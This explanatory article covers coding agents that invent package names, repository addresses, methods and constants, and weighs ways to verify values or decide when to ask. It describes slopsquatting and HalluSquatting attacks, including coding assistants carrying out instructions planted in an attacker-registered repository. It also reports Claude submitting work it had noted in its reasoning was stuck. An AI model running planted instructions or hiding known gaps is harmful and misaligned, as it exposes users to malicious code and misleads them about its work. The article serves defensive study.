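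Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, call these natural and induced hallucination. They tested both on the same 11 models and found induced hallucinations nearly twice as common, despite far fewer attempts to induce them. That difference is much smaller than the gap between 4% and 94%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the models, the choice of names and the unit of counting, since Krishna and colleagues calculated both rates per prompt.

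Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, saw a steeper rise in one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. After a retry, their detector still found suspect packages on 0% to 10% of routine prompts and 40% to 73% of prompts written as bait. The rise is more trustworthy than the percentages themselves, because 90 of the detector's 179 flags were for names that PyPI does list. Of those 90, 54 were for just six names, including `faiss` and `skimage`. These are the import names of well-known projects, so at least some of the flagged code was probably correct.

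The two rates can compound for agents. If a model invents a name and someone saves its answer in a README file or a set of instructions, the next agent to read that file receives the name from a source it has been told to follow. Models are least likely to flag an invented name in that situation.

### Slopsquatting and the harm so far

An invented package name usually fails to install, but anyone can register an unclaimed name on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. In slopsquatting, an attacker publishes harmful code under a name that models tend to invent. A developer or agent that runs the model's install command then installs the attacker's code. Once the attacker has registered the name, checking that the package exists no longer reveals that the model invented it.

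The attack depends on models repeating the same invented names. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The models repeated the invented name all ten times in 43% of cases and never repeated it in 39%. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found similar repetition in the names of agent skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Some invented skill names recurred in up to 7.8 of 10 attempts on average, and 15.0% of the distinct names matched those of PyPI or npm packages.

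An early experiment by the security researcher Bar Lanyado showed that people install such packages. ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* describes how Lanyado uploaded an empty Python package named `huggingface-cli`, a name that several models kept recommending although no such package existed. According to Spracklen and colleagues, developers downloaded it, and some added it to the list of packages that their own software requires.

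Churilov gives the best estimate of how often someone registers an invented name. About six months later, 25 of the 2,282 names (1.1%) had an owner. One of these packages had carried malware, and npm had removed it. Two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, whose owners could be attackers, researchers protecting the name, or developers who liked it.

An accidental release also tested whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. The list of names that all five models invented became public in April 2026 and stayed public for six months. In that time, 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones were registered, about 1% of each. This is weak reassurance, because the main comparison could reliably detect an effect only if publication had raised the rate from 1% to about 10.5%.

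Older malware may be the more immediate concern. The models kept recommending at least 23 package names that had hosted malicious code, even after the registries had removed those packages.

Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* gives the fullest account of an invented name spreading among agents. It traces the name `react-codeshift` to a single change in a public code repository in October 2025, which added 47 skills written by a language model. Two of the skills told agents to run `react-codeshift` with `npx`, which downloads an npm package and immediately runs it. The name appears to blend two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Other users copied the skills, one of them into more than 30 repositories, and someone translated them into Japanese. By January 2026, 237 repositories contained the instruction.

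Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, then registered the name and published a harmless package. It had about 74 downloads on the day of publication, mostly from automated scanners, and one to four a day after that. Downloads of other previously unclaimed names that Eriksen had registered fell to zero after the first day, so something was still trying to run this one. Eriksen attributes the continuing downloads to agents, although people following the same instructions would produce the same download statistics.

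Human-written documentation can also contain names of packages that don't exist. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the official documentation of MikroORM, a database library, and finding an instruction to run a package nobody had published. A model trained on that page, or an agent reading it, would repeat the mistake.

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, July 2026) extended the idea from packages to code repositories and called it HalluSquatting. A GitHub repository's address combines its owner and its name, as in `getify/You-Dont-Know-JS`. People tend to remember only the name, and the owner can't be deduced from it. The researchers gave six models only the name and asked for the command to copy the repository. For five famous repositories created between 2013 and 2018, the models got the owner wrong 0.9% of the time. For ten popular ones from 2025, they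 got it wrong 92.4% of the time, and in 53 of the 60 model-repository pairs they never got it right.

Age matters so much because the models could name the owner only if the repository had appeared in their training data. When it had not, they were not noticeably more hesitant and usually produced an address in the right format anyway. In a coding assistant with web access, the address was correct in 93.4% of the runs where the agent searched first and 0.9% of the runs where it did not, which shows that most of these errors were avoidable.

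Accounts of this work sometimes overstate it. For example, *Why Claude Code Invents Functions Your Codebase Doesn't Have* (Pilarinos, 2026) gives the attacks success rates of up to 85%, but in the original paper 85% is how often models made up a repository address in the cloning tests. When the researchers registered one such address and placed test instructions there, six coding assistants carried them out in 20% to 65% of trials. Those rates are still alarming, but these were controlled demonstrations on the researchers' own repository. Neither the researchers nor Eriksen or Churilov document a developer who lost anything to a package or repository registered under an invented name.

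### Invented methods, parameters and constants

Besides packages, agents invent methods, parameters and variables, which make up most of the names in a program. For instance, `df.remove_nulls()` looks natural beside the real methods of the Python table library pandas, but pandas has no such method. No central registry lists these names, so researchers have to run the code to find invented ones.

Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *DELULU*, did this for 1,951 samples in seven programming languages. Each sample contains real code from GitHub with a gap, a correct way to fill the gap, and an altered version that changes one method, parameter name, variable or import to something nonexistent. The researchers ran both versions and kept a sample only if the correct one worked and the altered one failed with the expected error.

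The researchers asked 11 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, to fill the gaps. The best model produced working code 84.5% of the time. In every model family, 0.7% to 2.0% of completions followed the invented version. The remaining failures could be other inventions or ordinary bugs. Neither figure represents everyday work, because the researchers selected samples that had misled other models.

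Recognizing invented identifiers was also hard. Eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic judged the correct and altered versions of every sample. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, judging both versions correctly in 92.1% of all samples and 83.4% of those involving imports. The weakest model did so in 52.3% of all samples.

Dasu and colleagues found invented methods even in answers to their solvable requests. MiniMax-M3 built part of a Java program on `CompletableFuture.delayedRun`, which Java's standard library does not contain. When a request named a fictional option for the Rust compiler, 16 of the 17 models treated it as real, and gpt-oss 120B added a troubleshooting table. In 18% of the failures on plausible but nonexistent things, the code was real and would run. The model attached the fictional name to it only in a comment or in the explanation, where checking the imports would not find it.

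The problem is probably worse in private code, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao et al., 2025) lists it as an open problem, because models have seen little or none of a company's own code in training. Pilarinos, whose company sells a search tool for coding agents, gives a plausible example. An agent calls `User.findByEmail`, the usual name in public code, in a project whose own method is `getUserByEmail`. It also writes a test that replaces `findByEmail` with a stand-in. The test passes because the stand-in supplies the missing method.

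There are no comparable rates for constants. *DELULU* leaves them out because it includes only inventions that cause a particular error when the code runs, and a wrong number usually causes none. Suppose a library's connection function has a parameter called `timeout`, measured in seconds. If an agent writes `timeout_ms=5000`, Python stops with an error identifying the unknown parameter. If it writes `timeout=5000`, thinking the unit is milliseconds, the program runs, but a connection that should time out after five seconds waits for 83 minutes. The rate at which models invent package names therefore can't be used to estimate the rate at which they invent values.

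## Finding the real value and checking remembered ones

An agent can often find a missing fact with a short search, as Spira and colleagues showed in their repository-address tests. A remembered value needs the same search because it may be outdated or invented.

### Where to look and when to stop

A sensible search starts with sources that describe this particular project and moves outward to sources that describe software, parts or rules in general.

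| Source, in order | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repository and its history | Names the project uses, values already in the code, who changed them and when | Whether a value in use is still right |
| Configuration and schemas | Column names, service addresses, units | Whether the live system has the same settings |
| The installed library | Which functions, parameters and defaults this version has | Which of them suits the task |
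| Official documentation | Published constants and rates, the meaning of a parameter | Which part, contract or version the project depends on |
| The web | Where the official source is | Whether an unofficial value applies here |

The repository may lack the thermistor's B value but contain a parts list with the part number, which you can use to find the right data sheet. Without the part number, a web search will turn up both 3950 and 3435, with no basis for choosing between them. An installed thermistor library might default to 3950, but that default isn't based on the part on this board.

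Searching the repository for names, as well as following import statements, helps agents find the real value. Mohammadi and colleagues compared the two methods on tasks where agents had to copy a value instead of importing it. Following imports found 40% of the connections that the edits depended on. Looking up every identifier in the edit found all of them, though only 4% of the results were relevant. Searching the repository's history can also help. For example, `git log -S cust_id` lists commits that added or removed that text, including commits to files that no longer exist.

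A remembered name also makes a good search term. Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* describes De-Hallucinator, a tool that uses the model's first attempt to retrieve related code from the project, then prompts the model again. In Pilarinos's example, a search for names similar to `findByEmail` might have found `getUserByEmail`.

An agent can stop searching as soon as it finds a current value from whoever has the authority to set it. Otherwise, it should stop once it has checked each place that could plausibly hold the fact. More activity does not necessarily make a search more thorough. In 144 runs by Mohammadi and colleagues with all the facts available, setups ranged from five tool calls to 79, yet every run passed every test. Extra effort also didn't help in the runs with withheld integers. An agent that keeps rereading unchanged files has probably finished its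 useful search and should tell the user where it looked.

### Checking names against a list

Even after an agent finds the right name, the model may write the one it learned in training. Mohammadi and colleagues renamed parts of Pydantic, a Python library for validating data, and recorded which names the models used. The code used only the new name for 30% of the changed items when five names were changed, and for 18% when ten were changed. The agent therefore has to check the finished code, not just the search results.

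The basic check for package names is a registry lookup. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) describe the steps in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*. A script extracts the top-level name from each import, drops the modules that come with Python and looks up the rest on PyPI. It flags any name that PyPI doesn't list, then looks for real packages whose names differ by one character, since a near match suggests a misspelling.

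They tried this on 1,134 samples of code that six models wrote for realistic tasks. The only names that failed the lookup were `dateutil` and `cv2`, which are import names of real packages. Adding an alias table that matched 15 such names to their packages removed every false alarm, and they found no invented names. Churilov found more invented names, probably because the tasks in this test mostly called for well-known libraries.

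A registry lookup can't check the functions and parameters inside a package. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) tested static analysis, which examines code without running it. They used the Python checkers Mypy and Pyright, along with lists of what each library contains, on code from six older or smaller models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. The tools found 14% to 85% of the invented library features, depending on the model and the benchmark.

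Those figures overstate how useful the warnings were. The researchers examined 600 failures by hand, 200 from each of three benchmarks. The tools had flagged 57%, 19% and 23% of them, but for the right reason in only 38%, 4% and 10%. The researchers estimated that even much better static tools could catch at most 48.5% to 77%. This is partly because an object's type in Python can depend on the data, and without the type a checker can't determine which methods the object has. In two of the benchmarks, over a third of the failures also came from vague requests, which inspecting the code couldn't fix.

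Finding an error did not reliably lead to a correct repair. When a second model received Pyright's findings on GPT-4's code for one benchmark, the share of programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that gave correct answers rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%. When reference data is missing, a program that runs but gives a wrong answer is worse than one that fails, as with the repaired script in Twiss's test.

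An agent can avoid some of these errors by reading the installed library directly. *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) builds its list of valid names this way to catch nonexistent parameters, which ordinary code checkers often miss. Reading the library also shows what the installed version accepts. One of the features counted as invented in the study by Miranda-Pena and colleagues was `use_line_collection`, a parameter for a Matplotlib plotting function. Older versions accepted it and newer ones don't, so the model may have remembered it correctly from old code.

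Official documentation can serve as the list when the library isn't installed. *Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that converts Android's documentation into a table of classes, methods and constants, and looks up every symbol in the generated code. For a chain such as `a.b().c()`, the tool determines the type of `a`, checks that this type has a method `b`, and then checks that the type `b` returns has a method `c`. It is designed to catch both mistakes in one example, where a model updating an audio player used the constant `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which does not exist, and called a real method on an object of the wrong class.

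The researchers tested the documentation check on 51 updates to old Android code, each attempted by two models. All of its warnings were correct, and it found 73% of one model's inventions and 90% of the other's. GPT-5-mini, given the same job, found 67% and 56%, and between a third and a half of its warnings were false. The documentation check missed arguments of the wrong type, faulty callbacks (functions that the library calls) and invented methods that shared a name with a real one. The test was small and covered only Android, but in this test, looking something up was clearly a better way to check that it existed than asking another model.

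A filter can also block invented package names as the model writes. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this in `pip install` commands by preventing the model from choosing any token that can't lead to one of 706,618 names on PyPI. Across five small models, it cut the share of recommended packages that did not exist from 3–8% to zero, but answers took 7% to 28% longer. The filter covers install commands in chat answers but not requirements files or the work of full coding agents. It also requires control over the model's token choices, so in practice only the model's provider or a team that runs the model itself can use it.

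### Names that exist but are wrong

A filter that blocks nonexistent package names can make an error harder to see. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that tries to install `google-protobuf`, which does not exist, instead of the real package, `protobuf`. Once the model has written `google-`, the filter allows only real names that begin that way, so the model can no longer name the right package and may install an unrelated one without raising an error. The researchers did not measure how often the real names that models wrote under the filter were the right ones.

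Wrong but real names are common elsewhere. Of the 68 broken updates in the Android study, 21 contained no invented symbol. In a larger sample from medical coding, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026, *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*) gave three recent models phrases from hospital records and asked for the matching codes in SNOMED CT, a standard list of clinical terms. Between 14% and 19% of the codes did not exist. Only 35% to 52% of those that did exist were right, and checking that a code exists would not have caught the wrong ones. The exact accuracy is open to question because the researchers' company sells a competing tool and used it to help label the correct answers.

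Some of the invalid codes had been retired or came from another country's edition, so the list used for checking has to match the date and place as well as the subject. Even a complete, current list can't catch a valid code applied to the wrong case. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025), a system for assigning diagnosis codes, rejects any code outside the official codebook but can still give a patient the code for a condition they don't have.

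A registry lookup also approves packages that attackers have registered, so Hillah and colleagues added a check of each package's age and listed author. In 600 more samples, which they generated by requesting obscure or invented libraries, the check flagged `pyzenith` and `chartcraft`. Both had passed the lookup but were less than six months old and had no listed author. Neither has been shown to be malicious, so these signs justify a closer look but not automatic blocking.

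Alias tables can hide malicious packages. If an attacker has registered a package called `cv2` and a script translates `cv2` to `opencv-python` before checking it, the script approves the real package while `pip install cv2` downloads the attacker's. Raj and Sahu avoid this by using their alias table only when PyPI has no package under the original name, but this can make correct code look suspicious. Their detector flagged `pil` 36 times, probably because `import PIL` normally loads the image library Pillow while PyPI also lists a separate package called `pil`.

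It is safer to check package names and import names separately. An agent should check the package names in install commands and requirements files against the registry. For imports, Python's `importlib.metadata.packages_distributions()` shows which installed package supplies each module, so the agent doesn't need an alias table.

None of these checks covers comments or explanations, where Dasu and colleagues found fictional names attached to working code. If a comment credits `dotenv-vault-lite`, the next person or agent to read it may try to install the package. Agents therefore need to look up package names in comments and documentation too.

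### Constants need a source and a test

If a coding agent has no registry to consult, it should find a source for the constant that applies to the project, and test the constant in a case where plausible wrong values would give a different result from the correct one.

The thermistor's real value is in the data sheet for the part number on the board. The table shows what happens if the board has a 3950 part and the firmware uses 3435, calculated with the earlier formula.

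| True temperature | Firmware reading | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | −3.4 °C | 3.4 °C |
| 25 °C | 25.0 °C | 0 °C |
| 30 °C | 30.8 °C | 0.8 °C |
| 55 °C | 60.0 °C | 5.0 °C |
| 85 °C | 96.1 °C | 11.1 °C |

Any temperature other than 25 °C can distinguish the two values, provided the difference between their results exceeds the test's tolerance. A test at 30 °C that accepts an error of one degree would pass with either value, but the same test at 55 °C would fail with the wrong one.

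The expected answer must also come from outside the code. If the agent calculates it with the same remembered B, the test will pass however wrong B is. The formula converts the resistance that Semiware's data sheet lists for its 3950 part at 55 °C to 55.1 °C with B = 3950 and 60.1 °C with B = 3435. A passing test shows that the code matches the data sheet, but the agent still has to check the parts list to make sure it's the right data sheet.

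If nobody can find the part number, someone with the board can measure the part's resistance in ice water. The formula predicts about 33.6 kΩ for a 3950 part and 28.7 kΩ for a 3435 part, a difference that a cheap meter can detect. An agent without access to the hardware can suggest this measurement, which may be easier for the user than finding an old data sheet.

The same approach works for tables, where the best test points are usually near or beyond whatever changed. Suppose income tax is 20% up to a threshold and 40% above it, and the threshold has just risen from 40,000 to 42,000. Testing an income of 30,000 won't reveal an outdated table, because the tax is 6,000 under both. An income of 50,000 will, because the tax is 12,000 under the old table and 11,600 under the new one.

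### Written sources that are out of date

A document in the repository can be a poor source if nobody has kept it current. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a written project standard and working code that contradicted it on points such as how to store amounts of money and where to get a fee rate. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the document on every disputed point. They did so even when the document required the worse practice and the code showed the better one.

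A separate experiment measured how much an outdated standard harms agents' decisions, with ten trials in each condition. Agents chose the better form in 100% of decisions with a correct standard, 33% with no standard and only the code to learn from, and 0% with an outdated standard.

The task instructions apparently told agents to reread the standard, which may partly explain this obedience. The disputes were also mostly about coding practice, not numerical values. Still, if `RATES.md` gives a card fee of 1.4% and the billing code uses 1.5%, we shouldn't count on an agent to notice that the document is old. The agent should report the conflict, because finding a number in either place doesn't show that it is current.

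A value found in a file needs a date and an owner, which the agent can record beside it in the code. The date should show when the value applies, since the last edit date can mislead. If someone reformatted an old tax table yesterday, the repository's history will make it look new. The owner is whoever can confirm or change the value. For a card fee, that is the payment processor or the person responsible for the contract, not the developer who typed the number.

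Mohammadi and colleagues recommend deleting outdated standards. Deletion alone is riskier for reference data, because the next agent may invent the missing value. It is better to replace the outdated value with a link to the current source.

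## Choosing between asking, a provisional value and stopping

If the search fails, the agent can ask for the value, use a provisional one, or leave a marked stub that stops the program. The choice depends mostly on how likely a guess is to be wrong and how much damage a wrong value could do before anyone notices.

### A rule for comparing the costs

Let q be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, and d the chance that someone catches a wrong value in time. An error that someone catches costs R in rework, and one that nobody catches causes a loss L. On average, a guess therefore costs

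q[dR + (1 − d)L]

while asking costs a fixed interruption, whatever the value turns out to be.

The table uses illustrative numbers, not measurements. The guess is wrong 40% of the time, rework costs 100 and a question costs 50, in dollars or any other unit. People catch 30% of wrong values if the agent doesn't flag the guess and 95% if it does.

| Loss if nobody catches the error | Unflagged guess | Flagged guess | Asking |
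|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5,612 | 438 | 50 |
| 200 | 68 | 42 | 50 |

A flagged guess that turns out to be wrong costs 100 with probability 0.95 and 20,000 with probability 0.05, or 1,095 on average. The guess is wrong 40% of the time, so its expected cost is 0.4 × 1,095 = 438.

Asking is best when the possible loss is 20,000. When it is 200, a flagged guess costs slightly less than asking, so the agent should flag its guess and carry on. The two options cost the same at a loss of 600. An unflagged guess costs the most in both rows. Flagging lowers the cost of a guess whenever an unnoticed error costs more than rework, however small the chance of error.

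Some systems use a fixed threshold instead. In a prompt from *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent rates from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open, and must ask a question if the rating reaches a set level. One level can't suit every missing value. With the numbers above, asking is better than a flagged guess once the chance of error passes 4.6% in the first row, but only once it passes 48% in the second.

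The agent also has to estimate q, and its own confidence is a poor guide, since models can describe a nonexistent package confidently and in detail. Counting the plausible values that remain after the search is safer. For the thermistor there are at least two, so the agent has no reason to treat 3950 as nearly certain.

The most likely value isn't always the best guess. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the board carries the 3950 part. A flagged guess of 3950 could let the device overheat if it is wrong, so L is 20,000 and the guess costs 438. A guess of 3435 is more likely to be wrong, but the error would only make the device switch off early. If L is 200 for that error, the guess costs 0.6 × 105, or 63.

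### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies only after a search, because a question costs the user 50 even if the agent could have found the answer by opening a file. A search that costs 5 and finds the value half the time saves a net 20 on average.

Such avoidable questions may be common. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something the task turned out to need. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project.

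Agents are not yet good at this kind of inference. The researchers built 64 tasks with five requirements each. The project contained evidence for all five, but the instruction covered at most two. In one task, the user asks for a module that retries failed payments, but the logs show that payments that time out have usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge those customers twice. Eight frontier models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower than when the instruction stated every requirement. In 21 of 100 failed runs that the researchers audited, the agent never fixed a problem that its own test had displayed.

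The agents could question a simulated user in these tasks, but the user didn't know the missing requirements either. A user may also not know the missing reference data, but someone who doesn't know B may still be able to read the part number off an invoice or send a photo of the board. The agent should ask for information the user is likely to have.

The user also has to read and check each flag, even when the guess is right. In the second row of the table, the figure for a flagged guess is only 8 lower than for a question. If checking the guess adds more than 8, asking is better.

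Asking is usually better when several values are missing at once, since one message can cover them all. Five flagged guesses like the one in the second row would cost 210, while asking five short questions in one message might cost little more than asking one. If the guesses are independent, the chance that all five are right is about 8%.

Unlike a provisional value, a marked stub contains no value that could be wrong. Its drawback is the delay until someone supplies the real value, so it is most useful when an error would have serious consequences and nobody is available to answer questions.

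### OpenAI's guidance on assumptions and questions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version), a public document describing the behavior OpenAI wants from its models, says a model should work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and ask questions "as appropriate". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a more direct rule from an earlier version: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate."

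That rule was a guideline, the weakest type of instruction in the Model Spec. Context alone can override a guideline, so a model might take a hurried request as permission to leave its assumptions unstated. The rule against lying was one level higher, where only an explicit instruction can override it. An agent that says 3950 came from a data sheet it never saw would break the rule against lying.

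OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. Agents should favor reversible steps and avoid bad surprises, but weigh these aims against finishing quickly.

The most specific advice is in OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*. GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes proposes a next step and waits for confirmation, so the guide offers prompts to keep it working. One prompt instructs the agent to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them. Another limits clarifying questions to cases where the task's scope changes significantly, something specific blocks the work, the user has to make a decision, or an action is irreversible or destructive.

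This advice agrees with the cost rule only if "reversible" describes the consequences of the value. Changing 3950 to 3435 in a source file is easy, but it won't repair a battery that has already overheated. An agent that considers only the edit would treat a guess at any missing constant as safe. "Blocked" is also ambiguous, because code can nearly always run with a guess. A developer could add that a missing value counts as a block if an error might injure someone or charge a customer.

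The prompt about reversible assumptions also discourages partial answers unless the agent cannot proceed. An agent might treat a marked stub as a partial answer and guess instead, so the developer should say that stubs are acceptable. Another prompt in the guide encourages persistence but doesn't mention assumptions. Developers who copy only that prompt should also ask the agent to flag guesses.

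Agents have good reasons to favor acting over asking. Many details are easy to change, and an agent that stops for each of them leaves the user doing much of the work. Agents can also ask about the wrong thing. In the tests described next, 74% of the questions that Claude Opus 4.6 asked on software tasks were about something other than the missing information. The case for asking is strongest when a value exists only in somebody's head or in a document the agent can't reach, because the agent can't find it by working longer.

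### Tests with missing facts

The closest test of missing reference data is *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026). They built three to five gaps into each of 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries. Of these gaps, 42% were missing information, such as the value a parser should return when it fails, 36% were ambiguous requests, and 22% were contradictions. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions that targeted a gap.

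The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, followed by how well it asked.

| Model and type of task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that targeted a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
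| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The shares of tasks solved fall so far partly because a single unresolved gap fails a task. The test also gives no credit for a flagged guess or a marked stub, so the scores don't measure how often the agents hid their guesses. Some of the missing values are also things someone has to decide, not look up. For example, one query counts "quick" pit stops, and no data sheet defines "quick" in seconds.

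The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing, but Claude often did. In 45% of the runs where Claude failed to do what the task intended, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway. Better detection would not help in those runs, because Claude already knew enough to ask or to flag the gap.

In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) used a separate agent to detect gaps. They tested the system on real software issues with information removed, which probably mixes missing facts with unclear wishes. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it resolved 69.4% of the issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It also asked fewer questions on simple tasks. *CONTRA* (2026), which compares several methods under a limit of five questions, reports that Edwards and Schuster's method still often fails to ask necessary questions.

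### Tests with unclear wishes

In most other benchmarks, the missing information is what the client wants. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 tasks on software jobs from the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent questioned a simulated client and then wrote the software without further help.

Agents completed far more tasks when they asked the client questions. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without contact with the client, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. The figures for GLM-5.3 Flash were 5%, 39% and 71%. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% after asking. But the instructions told the agents to ask about missing details, so these results show how much answers help, not whether agents would ask unprompted. The agents also stopped asking early, typically when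 only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements had been fully disclosed.

*SWE-Clar* also shows that the answers to an agent's questions can be wrong. Its simulated client had the full requirements, but at least 6.8% of its first-draft replies contained errors. A second model checked those drafts before the agent saw them, which doesn't happen with real users' replies.

This matters most when errors are expensive. Suppose 7% of answers are wrong, and people catch only 30% of those errors when the agent treats every answer as settled. Asking about the value with a possible loss of 20,000 would cost about 1,030 instead of 50. If the agent tests the answer and records its source, so that people catch 95% of the errors, the cost falls to about 127. The agent should therefore test the user's answer too, for example with the comparison to the data sheet at 55 °C.

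*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) altered short programming problems by removing the goal or a condition, or by making a term vague. A typical missing condition is that a list must be in descending order. The problems had no project files to search, so an agent could only ask or guess. GPT-4o, a much older model, solved 89% of the clear problems and 9% of the altered ones.

GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing conditions, the largest share among the eleven systems in *ClarEval*, and needed an average of 1.5 turns for each. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% and needed 2.4 turns. GPT-5-Coder tended to put all its questions in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder might ask about the type of data, wait for the reply, and then ask about the order. Each extra turn interrupts the user, so an agent should list all the information it lacks before it sends the first question.

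An agent that asks good questions may still build software that doesn't work well. In *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents had to build 480 projects from vague descriptions and could ask up to 16 questions about each. GPT-5.5 uncovered 74% of the hidden requirements and passed 37% of the test cases, while Claude Opus 4.8 uncovered 70% and passed 38%. On a subset of 50 projects, the researchers gave the models every recorded answer in advance. Four of the six models still did worse than with a single complete specification, which suggests that they had trouble combining scattered answers. A missing constant should cause less of this trouble because the answer is one number that belongs in one place.

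### When to ask

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer is worth at different points in a task. They removed a piece of information from the instructions and gave it to the agent later, without waiting for it to ask. They timed this relative to the number of steps the model normally took with complete instructions. The table shows the share of code repair tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

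| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Rule or threshold | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| Data source | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Domain knowledge | 75% | 92% | 67% | 92% | 67% |

In the missing-goal row, it is unclear what the user wants, while the other rows include missing facts. In the first three rows, an early answer was best, but even a very late one was better than none. The last row shows no clear pattern, probably because it covers only 12 combinations of task and model. The other rows are also small, with 21 to 31 combinations each.

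The code-repair results don't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that an answer after the halfway point is worse than no answer. Results from a set of short tasks with online tools came closer to supporting it. Agents succeeded 25% of the time when they received a missing data source 90% of the way through, compared with 33% when they never received it. A coding agent should ask early, but still ask if it discovers the gap late.

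Models did not ask early without being prompted. In 100 simulated office sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked in 52, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three.

However, asking before any work has started is too early. An agent can't ask which of seven rating columns to use until it has seen the columns. When Trinh and colleagues repeated their database test with Claude Opus 4.6 but took away its tools for exploring the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

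*SWE-Clar* suggests that the best time to ask is after the agent has read the project but before it writes code. In the main test, agents could inspect files while they questioned the client but could not start the software. When the researchers let two models mix questions with coding, the share of tasks completed fell from 49% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The researchers suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with current requirements. That risk is probably smaller for a single constant than for a whole product, but an agent still has to replace every use of an old guess when the answer arrives.

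### Runs that nobody is watching

Stopping to ask causes a much longer delay if the user has gone home. An agent that stops at 7 p.m. to ask about B could lose the whole night, including hours of work unrelated to temperature.

Asynchronous questions avoid most of this loss. According to OpenAI, developers can give GPT-6.2 a tool such as `request_user_input_async`, which sends a question and lets the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. For the thermistor, that work includes reading the sensor, logging its resistance, and writing a conversion function that takes B as an input. The agent can't finish the cut-off or confirm that it trips at 57 °C until it has B.

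None of the benchmarks above tests this arrangement directly. The nearest evidence is the code-repair results of Gulati and colleagues, whose agents also started without the missing information and received it partway through. Agents in the withheld-integer experiments typically finished the parts they could, but those parts were independent by design. In a real project, an agent has to work out which parts depend on the answer and list them so that it can return to them later.

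If possible, the agent should send its questions before the user leaves. It can spend the first few minutes reading the project without changing anything, then put all its questions in one message. Each question should say where the agent has looked and what it will do without a reply. For example, it could write, "Which thermistor is on the board? The parts list isn't in the repository. Until I know, the temperature function will stop with an error." The user can reply with a part number, or not reply if the default is acceptable.

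When no answer comes, the agent has to choose between a marked stub and a flagged guess. Suppose the stub has an expected loss of 200, made up of 50 for the user's eventual answer and 150 because nobody can test the cut-off until then. If the possible loss is 20,000, the stub is better because the flagged guess has an expected loss of 438. If the possible loss is 200, the guess is better because its expected loss falls to 42.

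These figures assume that people catch 95% of flagged errors, which requires someone to read the flag before the code goes into use. If an automatic process installs the new firmware overnight, the chance of catching the error may be close to zero. The guess then costs 0.4 × 20,000, or 8,000, even though the agent flagged it. In that case the agent should leave the stub, provided the device stays off when the conversion fails. Otherwise, it should keep the new firmware out of the automatic release until someone supplies B.

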